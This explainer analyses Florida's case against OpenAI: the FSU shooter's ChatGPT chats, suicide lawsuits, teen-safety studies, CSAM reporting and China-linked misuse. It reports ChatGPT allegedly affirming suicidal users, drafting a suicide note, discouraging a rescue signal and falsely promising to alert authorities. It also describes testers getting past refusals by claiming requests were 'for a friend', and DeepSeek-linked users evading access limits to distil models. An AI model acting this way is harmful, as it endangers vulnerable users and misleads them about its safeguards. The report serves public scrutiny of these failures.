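The chats are better evidence of Ikner's intent than of OpenAI's. In hindsight his questions look like preparation, which is presumably why prosecutors want a jury to read them, but in the published extracts he never says outright that he is going to shoot anyone. No OpenAI employee appears in the chats, so they can't show what anyone at the company intended. Evidence of that would have to come from OpenAI's own files, and it matters mainly to the state's criminal theory of aiding and abetting.

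### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

This part of the dispute matters most to a consumer case because OpenAI's safety claims are harder to defend if its product failed to react to obvious warnings.

In OpenAI's favor, the warnings were a small part of a long record of ordinary conversation. The chat records contain 13,000 messages over about 13 months, or more than 30 a day counting both sides, and prosecutors put about 200 of them, less than 2 percent, into evidence. Students, journalists and novelists also ask about school shootings, and millions of Americans own guns. ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, so if OpenAI reported every flagged user to the police, a system that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would lead it to report 9,000 innocent people a week.

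However, the pattern on the morning of April 17 was much easier to detect than anything in the previous year's chats. The questions about victims, guns and crowds all came within about two and a half hours and concerned one named campus. A filter that checks the whole session should have a good chance of catching that pattern, though one that checks each message separately could miss it.

Catching it would not have required a call to the police either. ChatGPT could have stopped answering questions about guns and crowds, which would inconvenience an innocent user very little. False alarms are therefore a rather weak objection to refusals, though a serious one to automatic police reports. A refusal might not have stopped Ikner, since he had the guns and could have searched elsewhere. A police report had a better chance, but only if someone at OpenAI had reviewed the conversation and reached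 the right police force within those two and a half hours.

ClickOrlando reported that ChatGPT at times suggested a counselor and a crisis line when Ikner described loneliness and low self-worth. The published extracts contain no comparable response to his questions about a shooting at FSU. On this evidence, the safeguards of early 2025 could detect a user's distress but were poor at detecting that a user might hurt other people.

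ChatGPT was also poor at connecting one conversation with another. In September 2024 Ikner wrote that he was talking to a 15-year-old girl online and asked whether this was legal. ChatGPT said it was not. The following March he asked how to get intimate pictures from a long-distance girlfriend, and ChatGPT drafted a polite request for him. The Phoenix thought that ChatGPT had either lost track of the girl's age or treated the girl and the girlfriend as different people. If it could not link those conversations, it probably could not have linked a year of remarks about suicide and McVeigh to a question about crowds.

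A Florida prosecutor's office already had the chats, so the state did not need a subpoena to learn any of this. The state still lacked information from OpenAI about whether the account ever triggered a warning, whether a person looked at it, what the company's rules required at that point, and when the company called the police.

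## Harm to minors, suicide and self-harm

When Phoenix Ikner described loneliness, ChatGPT at times suggested a counselor and a crisis line. But families who have sued OpenAI over suicides allege that it went along with other users' plans to kill themselves. Their lawsuits and a handful of studies are the main public evidence for two of the concerns Uthmeier named on April 9. There is good evidence that ChatGPT sometimes gave dangerous answers to vulnerable people in 2025, but much weaker evidence about how often this happened and whether it caused any deaths.

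### How a conversation could do harm

Florida's theory starts with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. Sycophancy comes partly from training. People rate a model's answers and tend to prefer those that agree with them, so the model learns to produce more of those. This does little damage when someone wants praise for a poem, but it is harmful when a user says he is worthless and the chatbot agrees.

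The Florida Attorney General's Office quoted OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o, the model Raine and Enneking used, had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI published this statement on April 29, 2025, at least two weeks after Adam Raine died, so it does not show how the model had treated him. The office also cited a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio proves little, because most of what people ask is harmless and "yes" is often the right answer.

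Memory and a human-like manner could make ChatGPT's agreement with users more persuasive. ChatGPT can bring up a user's troubles from earlier chats, as a friend would. It writes as "I", uses the language of feelings and often offers to keep talking. The state argues that young users in particular may come to think someone is there, and confide in ChatGPT instead of in people. Memory could equally help ChatGPT notice that someone is getting worse over several weeks, but Ikner's chats suggest the early 2025 version was not good at this.

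Long conversations are a further problem because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. In a short exchange, a remark about suicide stands out, and the model has learned to respond with a helpline. After hundreds of messages about death as a philosophical subject, the same remark resembles the earlier messages, and the model may continue the discussion without suggesting a helpline. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls long conversations a "particularly challenging setting".

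### Adam Raine and Joshua Enneking

Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam, a 16-year-old who lived in California, from his family and coached him toward suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called the suit the first of its kind against the company.

Florida repeated much of their account in the June complaint. ChatGPT allegedly told Adam that it "won't try to talk you out of your feelings" and wrote a suicide note for him. When he said he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to. This exchange is probably the most damaging for OpenAI, because Adam was describing a way to be rescued, and the company's defense in the FSU case, that ChatGPT gave "factual responses", does not cover that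 reply.

Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old from Florida, died in 2025, and his mother, Karen, sued that November. According to the state's summary of her complaint, ChatGPT insulted him, gave him tips on buying a gun, and told him it would alert the authorities if he described specific and imminent plans, but then did not alert them. Daily Citizen's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Causing Consumers to Harm Themselves, Others* reported that he updated ChatGPT each time he completed a step.

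Uthmeier called Enneking "one of the reasons we are suing" in a post on June 4. He also said ChatGPT had "affirmed Joshua's lack of self-worth", as quoted in The Capitolist's *Florida sues OpenAI* (2026). If so, the insults fit the sycophancy theory better than they first appear to, because ChatGPT was agreeing with a depressed man's opinion of himself.

The alleged promise to alert the authorities could matter most in a consumer case. If ChatGPT described a safety feature that did not exist, it gave a customer false information about the product when he badly needed the truth. OpenAI could reply that a chatbot's mistaken answer, unlike an advertisement, is not a claim by the company. Yet in the June complaint the state mentions Enneking only twice, once as a bullet point in a list of violent incidents and once in passing, and neither time says that he was a Floridian.

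Both lawsuits are at an early stage. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge handle shared preliminary questions, but each family must still prove its own case. The coordinated cases are now before Judge Ethan Schulman, who approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

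By December 1 the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from strict liability for defective products. Schulman does not appear to have decided this, and no jury has heard either case. The argument would not help OpenAI much against Florida's consumer claim, because FDUTPA covers both goods and services.

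These are five of the people whose deaths led to suits in the California group:

| Person | Age | Home | Minor? | Floridian? |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | California | Yes | No |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Georgia | Yes | No |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | Lebanon | Yes | No |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 | Florida | No | Yes |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Texas | No | No |

None of them was a minor from Florida. Only Raine's and Lacey's cases involved minors, out of the eight early cases that the plaintiffs' lawyers described when they asked for coordination, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

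In its June complaint, the state does not name any Florida child who died or was injured after using ChatGPT. It describes Sam Nelson, who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him two drugs were safe to combine, as a "Texas teen", but the article it cites calls him a college student. A 14-year-old Florida boy's suicide led to an earlier lawsuit, but that suit was against Character.AI, a different chatbot company.

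When Uthmeier wrote on April 9 that OpenAI's activities "have hurt kids", the best-known cases about ChatGPT involved children from other states. Florida can still bring a deception claim without a case involving a Florida child, because it only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead consumers.

### Tests with invented teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns against online harms, tested ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 for its report *Fake Friend* (2025). In the first part, researchers opened free accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. Bridget was depressed, Sophie was fixated on her weight, and Brad was curious about alcohol and drugs. The researchers had 20 prepared prompts for each and up to two hours to work through them. ChatGPT advised Bridget on self-harm within two minutes, produced a suicide plan after 65 minutes and wrote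 goodbye notes after 72. When it refused a request, the researchers got around the refusal by saying the request was for a friend or a presentation.

They then sent each of the 60 prompts to GPT-4o 20 times through OpenAI's programming interface (API) and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers (53 percent) harmful. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review of the research, reports 44 percent for the self-harm persona. That implies about 58 percent for the eating-disorder and drug personas combined, so the overall figure somewhat overstates the problem for self-harm and understates it for the other two.

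The group chose prompts that probed for failures, and its own staff graded the answers. The 1,200 answers also came through the API, where the model had no information about the account holder's age. The two percentages therefore don't measure how often the model fails in conversations with teenagers.

Still, the test is good evidence that ChatGPT's protections could fail quickly and repeatedly. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning but then provided a detailed, personalized plan. This could be more useful to Florida in a deception claim than a disputed death. But CCDH tested GPT-4o before OpenAI introduced parental controls, while Florida quotes safety claims that it found online in June 2026. A similar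 result from the 2026 product would be much stronger evidence that those claims were false.

Florida's use of the second study is misleading. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) tested ten chatbots: ChatGPT, a customized version of it, Google's Gemini, three therapy apps, two Character.AI role-playing bots and two companion bots, Nomi and Replika. Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, posed as three troubled teenagers and asked each bot to support six bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating an older teacher. He reported 19 endorsements in 60 attempts, or 32 percent, although his tables add up to 20.

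In the June complaint, the state wrote that 90 percent of the time, chatbots "including ChatGPT" supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month, and that 30 percent of the time they supported her wish to cross "into eternity" with her AI friends. Clark scored each of ten bots once on each of six ideas, so 90 percent means that nine bots supported the plan, not that ChatGPT supported it 90 percent of the time. ChatGPT endorsed one of the six ideas, most likely the month in the bedroom, while Nomi endorsed five.

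Clark also found that every bot responded firmly to explicit talk of self-harm, and he was not sure that the three bots that approved of "eternity" had understood it to mean suicide. His conversations lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so they can't show whether safeguards weaken over weeks. He tried each idea only once, and a second run could have come out differently. The study is a reasonable warning about companion bots but weak evidence against ChatGPT.

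The state stretched other research in a similar way. It cited a study of teenagers' attachment to AI "such as ChatGPT", but according to its title, the study examined companion chatbots through teenagers' posts on Reddit. The state also cited a Florida Atlantic University study in which 15 percent of teenage chatbot users said a bot had encouraged risky behavior or self-harm, but those teenagers were describing chatbots in general.

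### Loneliness, dependence and suicidal users

Florida also cites *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), an experiment on loneliness and dependence that included only adults. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people, with an average age of 39.9, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

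People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. Florida reported this correctly but presented it as corroborating research on addiction in teenagers. The trial also does not show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long people talked, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the researchers could not attribute that to ChatGPT either, because every group used a chatbot.

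The randomized part of the trial is evidence against the state's theory that a more human-like manner increases dependence. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people who had the emotionally engaging voice were less dependent on ChatGPT than people who used text. That advantage disappeared with heavy use, though, and results from adults who chat for five minutes a day are weak evidence about teenagers who chat for hours.

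In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from data on real users that about 0.15 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the 900 million weekly users the company reported in April 2026, that would be about 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, that its system wrongly flags some conversations, and that the estimate could change materially.

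The figure does not show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. Many people who think about suicide will mention it to anyone or anything they confide in, so the number could be just as high if ChatGPT helped most of them. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without ChatGPT, and because suicide is rare, they would need an enormous number of participants. In a case about a single death, a court would learn more from the full chat logs and the person's medical history than from any of these studies.

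The estimate is better evidence of what OpenAI knew. From October 2025 at the latest, the company could not plausibly treat suicidal users as a few isolated cases. This could help Florida show that any violations were willful, which it must do to obtain civil penalties.

### OpenAI's protections

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan of safety changes, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It has since introduced several protections:

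- **Parental controls**, from September 2025. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can, for example, turn off memory or set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT.
- **Alerts** to a linked parent, which OpenAI says it sends in "limited situations".
- **Crisis routing**, which passes conversations that show acute distress to models that follow safety rules more consistently. OpenAI has also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks.
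- **Age prediction**, from January 2026. OpenAI estimates from an account's details and pattern of use whether the user is under 18, and applies stricter settings if so.

Florida complains that linking is voluntary, that OpenAI does not verify ages, and that parents cannot see what their children have told ChatGPT.

The first complaint is fair. Mathias Habib's father told The San Francisco Focal that the family had felt their son was "totally safe" with ChatGPT, and parents who feel that way have little reason to link an account. But OpenAI could not require children to link accounts without knowing which users are children. A 15-year-old who entered an adult's birthdate would avoid the requirement unless age prediction identified him as a minor, so the first two complaints are largely about the same problem.

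The state overstated the second claim, that the free version has no "gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". The CCDH researchers it cites had to enter a birthdate to open their free accounts, although nobody checked it. That part of the complaint also does not mention age prediction. The state could reasonably answer that age prediction is an estimate, not verification, since some teenagers will pass as adults and some adults will get a teenager's settings.

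Giving parents full access to chats would have a drawback that the state does not discuss. Some teenagers ask ChatGPT about things they are afraid to raise at home, including trouble with their parents. Alerting parents in an emergency is easier to justify than letting them read every chat.

It is uncertain how well the protections work. OpenAI tested its updated GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and scored it as following the company's rules 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version. It also estimated that the model was more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations. OpenAI wrote the rules and ran the tests itself. It designed the tests to be hard, so the remaining 9 percent is not the failure rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also reported that the clinicians who graded answers for it agreed with one another only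 71 to 77 percent of the time.

Independent research suggests partial improvement. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, newer chatbots respond much better when a simulated teenager says outright that they want to die, but other tests with simulated teenagers still found serious failures. None of the studies described here tested OpenAI's parental alerts or age prediction.

Habib's death is the most serious challenge to OpenAI's account, because it came after most of these changes. His family alleges that in late March 2026 the 15-year-old asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself, and that it did not end the conversation or alert emergency services. On April 22, thirteen days after Uthmeier's announcement, he allegedly asked it to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it complied. If the chat logs match these allegations, the safeguards failed to respond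 to about as explicit a warning as a user can give. It is not publicly known whether ChatGPT was treating him as a minor.

Parental controls and age checks would not have helped Enneking, who was 26. For adults, OpenAI has to rely on crisis routing and on contacting someone outside the conversation. As with the FSU chats, false alarms are a much bigger problem when OpenAI reports users to the police than when ChatGPT only changes its replies, and more than a million people a week may show signs of suicidal intent. Alerting a contact the user has chosen, an option in OpenAI's 2025 plan, is a sensible compromise, but it only helps people who set it up before a crisis.

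### Children's data

Florida also objects to OpenAI's age checks on privacy grounds. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires an online service to notify parents and get their consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. In the June complaint, the state accepts that this duty applies when a company has "actual knowledge" that such children use its service, and argues that OpenAI had that knowledge from widespread news coverage.

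This argument is weak because knowing that some children use ChatGPT does not mean knowing that a particular user is a child, and OpenAI can point to its terms, which exclude children under 13. The state's figure of tens of thousands of Florida users under 13 is plausible given Florida's size, but the state gives no source for it. Much better evidence would be chats in which children told ChatGPT their age or school grade and OpenAI kept collecting their data. OpenAI holds those records, so they would have been an obvious demand for civil investigators.

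The state also wrote that it was bringing no federal claims and cited federal law only as a standard for judging OpenAI's conduct under Florida law. Its demands go further than COPPA. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice, parental consent, a way to opt out and limits on how much it collects. "Minors" would include 13- to 17-year-olds, whom COPPA does not protect. Raine, Lacey and Habib were all in that age group, so complying with COPPA would not have required OpenAI to treat them differently.

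Other plaintiffs have since taken up the data issue. On October 13, 2026, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court in California over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data, and eight more states raised similar concerns in lawsuits the next day (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

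## Child sexual abuse material and data reaching China

The lawsuits over suicide and the FSU shooting are public, as are many of the chats. Florida has published almost nothing comparable on its other two grounds, child sexual abuse material and data reaching China, and it left both out of the June complaint. Most of the useful evidence comes from OpenAI, the national clearinghouse for child exploitation reports, and Florida's own arrest announcements. Offenders clearly use AI tools, and people in China have clearly misused OpenAI's models, but Florida has shown very little evidence that OpenAI did anything unlawful on either ground.

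### What the CSAM claim could mean

Reuters' report on the April 9 video described a link between ChatGPT and "child sex abuse", a broader term than child sexual abuse material (CSAM). On April 21, Uthmeier alleged that ChatGPT had been used in relation to CSAM, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*. Neither account explains what the user did or how ChatGPT responded. There are at least four possibilities, which would make very different cases against OpenAI.

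The most serious possibility is that someone used ChatGPT to make an abusive image. OpenAI's software would then have produced illegal material, and the state could fairly ask why the company's filters didn't block it.

Someone could also have used it to write sexual text about minors. Such text would probably not count as CSAM in Florida, where the legal definition covers images, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026). It could still break OpenAI's rules and perhaps other laws.

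An offender may instead have uploaded images he already had, for example to alter them. OpenAI's responsibility would then depend largely on how it responded. If it detected the images, refused the request and reported the user, its safeguards would have worked.

Finally, an offender could ask for help with grooming, which means winning a child's trust to abuse them. The closest public example from Florida is the message ChatGPT drafted for Phoenix Ikner asking a girlfriend for intimate pictures. She may have been the 15-year-old he had mentioned months earlier. Uthmeier's office did not mention the exchange when it announced the criminal investigation.

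### What OpenAI's reports count

US companies must report suspected CSAM on their services once they become aware of it. They report it to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to the police.

OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That was 69 percent more than the 75,027 reports it counted for the first half of 2025.

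These figures count OpenAI's reports, not the abusive images ChatGPT has made. OpenAI files a report when it finds CSAM or child endangerment on its platforms, whoever created the material. It may file several reports about one user or one image, and the figures also include follow-up reports on serious cases. Reports can therefore far outnumber offenders. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement had received more than 70 tips about one man arrested in Florida in March 2026 (FDLE, 2026).

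OpenAI's figures also extend beyond Florida and the United States. Across all companies, only 9 percent of reports in 2025 came from the US, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

The 69 percent rise could reflect more abuse, more users or better detection, and the totals alone don't show which. For a service with 900 million weekly users, a count near zero would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the company was not looking for this material.

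NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives a better idea of what offenders do with AI. NCMEC received more than 1.5 million AI-linked reports in 2025, but 1.1 million came from Amazon and contained nothing investigators could act on. It sorted the others as follows:

| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---:|
| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools, without prompts | More than 145,000 |
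| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how it was used | More than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with uploaded images and text prompts | More than 30,000 |
| CSAM in AI training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | More than 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

NCMEC did not break these categories down by company. However, OpenAI filed 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 alone, about ten times the total in the "generating or possessing" category for the whole year. The great majority of OpenAI's reports must therefore have concerned something else or contained too little detail for NCMEC to classify.

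OpenAI also does reasonably well on a basic test of report quality. It was not among the 12 companies, including Character.AI's parent company and xAI, that NCMEC named because more than half of their reports lacked enough information to work out where the offense took place. Police can do little with such reports because they can't send them to the right place.

None of these numbers measures what OpenAI missed, and outsiders would struggle to measure it themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate was able to pose as a depressed 13-year-old to test ChatGPT's answers on self-harm, but researchers who tried to make it produce child sexual abuse images could be committing a crime. Florida would therefore have had an obvious reason to subpoena OpenAI's internal test results, but it is not publicly known whether the civil investigators asked for them.

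### The Florida prosecutions

In its April 21 release, the Florida Attorney General's Office cited two prosecutions as examples of the state's action on AI-related crime. Neither has a public connection to ChatGPT.

One case involved a Volusia County teacher sentenced to 135 years in prison. The Florida Attorney General's Office now describes some of his material as AI-generated, and the Florida Department of Law Enforcement reported that detectives found AI-generated abuse files while reviewing his online accounts. But the office's announcement of the sentence, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces 135-Year Prison Sentence for Predator*, did not mention AI. The investigation started with a tip from Discord. The man was convicted of possessing child pornography and of sexual conduct with an animal, so little can be inferred about AI from the length of his sentence.

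In the other, more relevant case, a man from Sanford faces 100 charges, including 46 counts of possessing AI-generated CSAM. He has not been convicted. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces One Hundred Criminal Charges for Predator Arrested* (2026), the investigation began with a tip about a user prompting an AI tool to create CSAM. The office did not name the tool, and neither did FOX 35's *'House of Horrors'* (2026), which drew on the arrest affidavit. The tool could equally have been ChatGPT, a rival's product or a model running on his own computer. If the office had known it was ChatGPT, it would probably have said so in a release about OpenAI.

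In December 2025, FDLE (2025) announced the arrest of an Apopka man on six counts of possessing CSAM, after NCMEC passed on a tip that an OpenAI user had accessed abusive images. Uthmeier's office did not cite this case. It supports his vague claim of a "link" between OpenAI's technology and crime, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI did something wrong. The tip most likely came from OpenAI, in which case the company's reporting led to the arrest.

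Later arrests followed the same pattern with other tools, so Florida's problem with offenders using AI is not specific to OpenAI. In July 2026, after xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, reported an X user, deputies arrested a Parkland man accused of creating AI-generated abuse images, according to Local 10's *Parkland man accused of creating AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (2026). That month FDLE also arrested a Pensacola man after a user of an "AI-powered application" uploaded four abusive files (FDLE, 2026).

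### Florida's two new laws

Florida passed two laws on CSAM in 2026, and some coverage credited the wrong one with dealing with AI.

HB 245 replaces "child pornography" with "child sexual abuse material" throughout Florida's statutes. Lawmakers wrote into the bill that the new term is not intended to change the definition or any offense, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/HB 245* (2026). Jacksonville Today wrongly reported that the bill would capture material produced by AI and close a loophole. There was little to close, because Florida already had a separate crime of "generated child pornography", and the state's main definition already covered images altered to show an identifiable child.

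HB 1159 raised the offense covering generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from a third-degree to a second-degree felony, increasing the maximum prison term from five years to 15. It also made transmitting generated CSAM a second-degree felony, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 1159*. Both chambers passed the bill with no votes against. Governor DeSantis approved it on March 31, nine days before the OpenAI announcement. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that Uthmeier joined him at an event about the bill that day.

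The new transmission offense covers a person who "reasonably should have known" what he or she was sending. A prosecutor might eventually try to apply it to AI companies by arguing that a company transmits an image when its chatbot returns one to a user. That reading is untested, and the law is aimed mainly at people who share such images with each other. The new offense and the heavier penalties took effect on July 1, 2026, so they cannot apply to anything OpenAI did before Uthmeier announced his investigation or filed his lawsuit.

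### OpenAI's Child Safety Blueprint

On April 8, the day before Uthmeier's video, OpenAI released proposals for fighting AI-enabled child exploitation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Introduces Policy Blueprint for Child Protection* (2026) reported the release that morning. There is no public sign that either announcement prompted the other.

The blueprint, OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), has three parts. It recommends that state legislatures ban AI-generated and digitally altered CSAM, make it clearly illegal to attempt to create such material even when the model refuses, and protect companies that detect, report and test for it in good faith. It recommends that AI companies send fuller reports to NCMEC, with details such as the prompt, the user's identifiers and whether the image appears to be AI-generated. It also recommends building safeguards into AI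 products, including refusals, detection of users who keep rewording a blocked request, and human review of high-risk cases.

Florida had already adopted much of the legislative program. It had outlawed generated CSAM, and HB 1159 protects people who in good faith give the police links or passwords to report it. OpenAI wants broader protection that would also cover safety testing. This would help the company but also help fill the gap in evidence about how often its filters fail.

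The blueprint recommends that companies bundle reports by user or incident instead of sending one report per file. OpenAI's reports in early 2026 averaged almost exactly one piece of content each, so it does not seem to have done much bundling yet. If it starts, the number of reports could fall sharply without any fall in abuse.

The blueprint provides little evidence about ChatGPT. It sets out what "providers" should do, often "where feasible", and gives no figures on how well OpenAI's safeguards work. The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah welcomed it, but wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* that a voluntary framework is only as strong as its specific commitments and the industry's willingness "to be held accountable against them". They co-chair an AI task force on which OpenAI is an industry co-chair, so they were not hostile reviewers.

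Florida has published no evidence that OpenAI misdescribed its safeguards against child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or offered an image tool with unreasonably weak ones. Florida did not mention CSAM in its criminal subpoenas of April 21, but it did request OpenAI's policies on reporting crimes, which might cover its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

### The CHINA Prevention Unit

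Uthmeier's interest in China predates his interest in OpenAI. On February 5, 2026, he launched the Consumer Harm from International Nefarious Actors (CHINA) Prevention Unit within his office. Its job is to identify threats to Floridians' data and economic security from China and other foreign adversaries, demand information from companies and take enforcement action, according to the office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches CHINA Prevention Unit to Counter Foreign Adversaries*. He formed it by "repurposing" existing resources, according to White & Case's *Florida Attorney General establishes dedicated unit to combat foreign adversary threats* (2026).

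The unit mainly uses FDUTPA and state privacy laws. Cooley's *Florida Attorney General Launches ‘CHINA Prevention Unit’ Targeting Foreign Adversary Data Sharing* (2026) explains that a consumer statute can apply to a national security concern because the state may consider it deceptive for a company's privacy policy not to disclose that people in China can access customers' data.

Its early targets fit this theory well. The unit subpoenaed Shein, the fast-fashion retailer, over deceptive practices and data privacy. It also wrote to nine medical device companies with alleged Chinese ties, asking whether the Chinese government had ever requested or compelled them to share data. Before the unit existed, Uthmeier's office had subpoenaed:

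- Lorex, which makes security cameras and baby monitors;
- Contec, which makes medical devices and allegedly routed patient data through Chinese servers;
- TP-Link, which sells Wi-Fi routers.

In these cases the state suspects a company of having ties to China that could expose its customers. That is reasonable to investigate, because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations based there to cooperate with its intelligence services. But OpenAI is an American company, and in most plausible scenarios it would be a victim of China rather than a partner.

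The unit can still investigate US companies that have foreign ownership, foreign control or arrangements that give foreigners access to data, according to *Florida’s “CHINA” Prevention Unit and the Rise of State-Level China Enforcement* (Harrington and Stocking, 2026). The paper's July 2026 account of the unit's work does not include OpenAI. The unit may have helped with the April investigation, but no published document shows that it did.

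In the video, Uthmeier introduced his concern about China by saying that AI "is built on its ability to gather data", according to Townhall. OpenAI's store of private conversations would interest a foreign intelligence service. But he spoke of data and technology together, although they could reach China in different ways.

### Theft and hacking

The best-known break-in at OpenAI has no established link to China. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker broke into the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff that no customer information had been stolen, and they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. They did not announce the breach publicly, which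 gives some reason to ask whether the company has kept anything else quiet.

In *Influence and Cyber Operations* (2024), OpenAI described a later hacking attempt by SweetSpecter, a group it believed was based in China. The group posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and emailed OpenAI employees an attachment containing malware. OpenAI said the attack failed.

This is good evidence that people in China want to get into OpenAI's systems, but no evidence that they have succeeded. Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in describing attacks as failures. A successful theft might have stayed secret, or OpenAI might not have noticed it. Florida could have checked for one by subpoenaing the company's records of security incidents, but it has not made any such subpoena public.

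### ChatGPT users linked to China

There is much stronger evidence that people linked to China use ChatGPT for hostile purposes. OpenAI has published it regularly in its threat reports, which describe accounts it has banned:

- In February 2025, it described accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a tool to monitor social media for posts about protests in the West. The users claimed that the tool was for Chinese security services.
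- In June 2025, it judged that four of the ten operations in its latest report probably came from China. One had generated posts on both sides of divisive political arguments in the United States.
- In February 2026, it described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused.

These cases give some support to Uthmeier's statement about technology that "could be used against America", but not to his concern about data. Someone in China who asks ChatGPT to fix code does not learn what other users have told it.

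The cases in the threat reports are also ones that OpenAI caught. The company chooses which cases to publish and can't report on accounts it has not found, so readers can't tell from the reports how common this use is. A state could argue that OpenAI should do more to keep such users out, but that argument would be hard to turn into a claim that the company misled or injured consumers in Florida.

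### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need to break into any system or see the strong model's internal workings. The cheaper model is usually less capable than the original, but the method can save a great deal of research and computing power. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models.

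OpenAI has repeatedly accused DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, of evading its safeguards. In April 2025, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a statement in which OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had bypassed those safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. In a memo to the same committee on February 12, 2026, OpenAI said users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, including by routing requests through third parties to hide their source.

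The memo, which OpenAI sent to Congress eight weeks before Uthmeier's video, is the best public support for his claim that OpenAI's technology was reaching China. He may have had it in mind when he spoke of "concerns", but he did not mention it. OpenAI is not a neutral source, since it competes with DeepSeek and benefits if Washington treats Chinese rivals as copycats. But OpenAI was also admitting that its own restrictions had failed, which makes the core of the claim more believable.

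The memo does not help Florida much, even if all of it is true. Distillation copies a model's abilities, not its users' conversations. It most directly harms OpenAI, so the state would have to explain why OpenAI should pay penalties for having its product copied.

### Commercial data sharing

OpenAI could also let data reach China through ordinary business, for instance by selling it or by using a supplier whose staff in China could see it. This route comes closest to what the CHINA Prevention Unit was set up to investigate and to a conventional deception claim.

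There is no public evidence that OpenAI's user data has reached China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking software developers there from its API. Since April 2025, Justice Department rules have also restricted commercial transactions that would give China and five other countries access to Americans' sensitive personal data in bulk. Like most large technology companies, OpenAI does pass some user information to outside suppliers. An investigator could reasonably use a subpoena to find out who they are and where their staff work, but the use of suppliers does not by itself show that data reached China.

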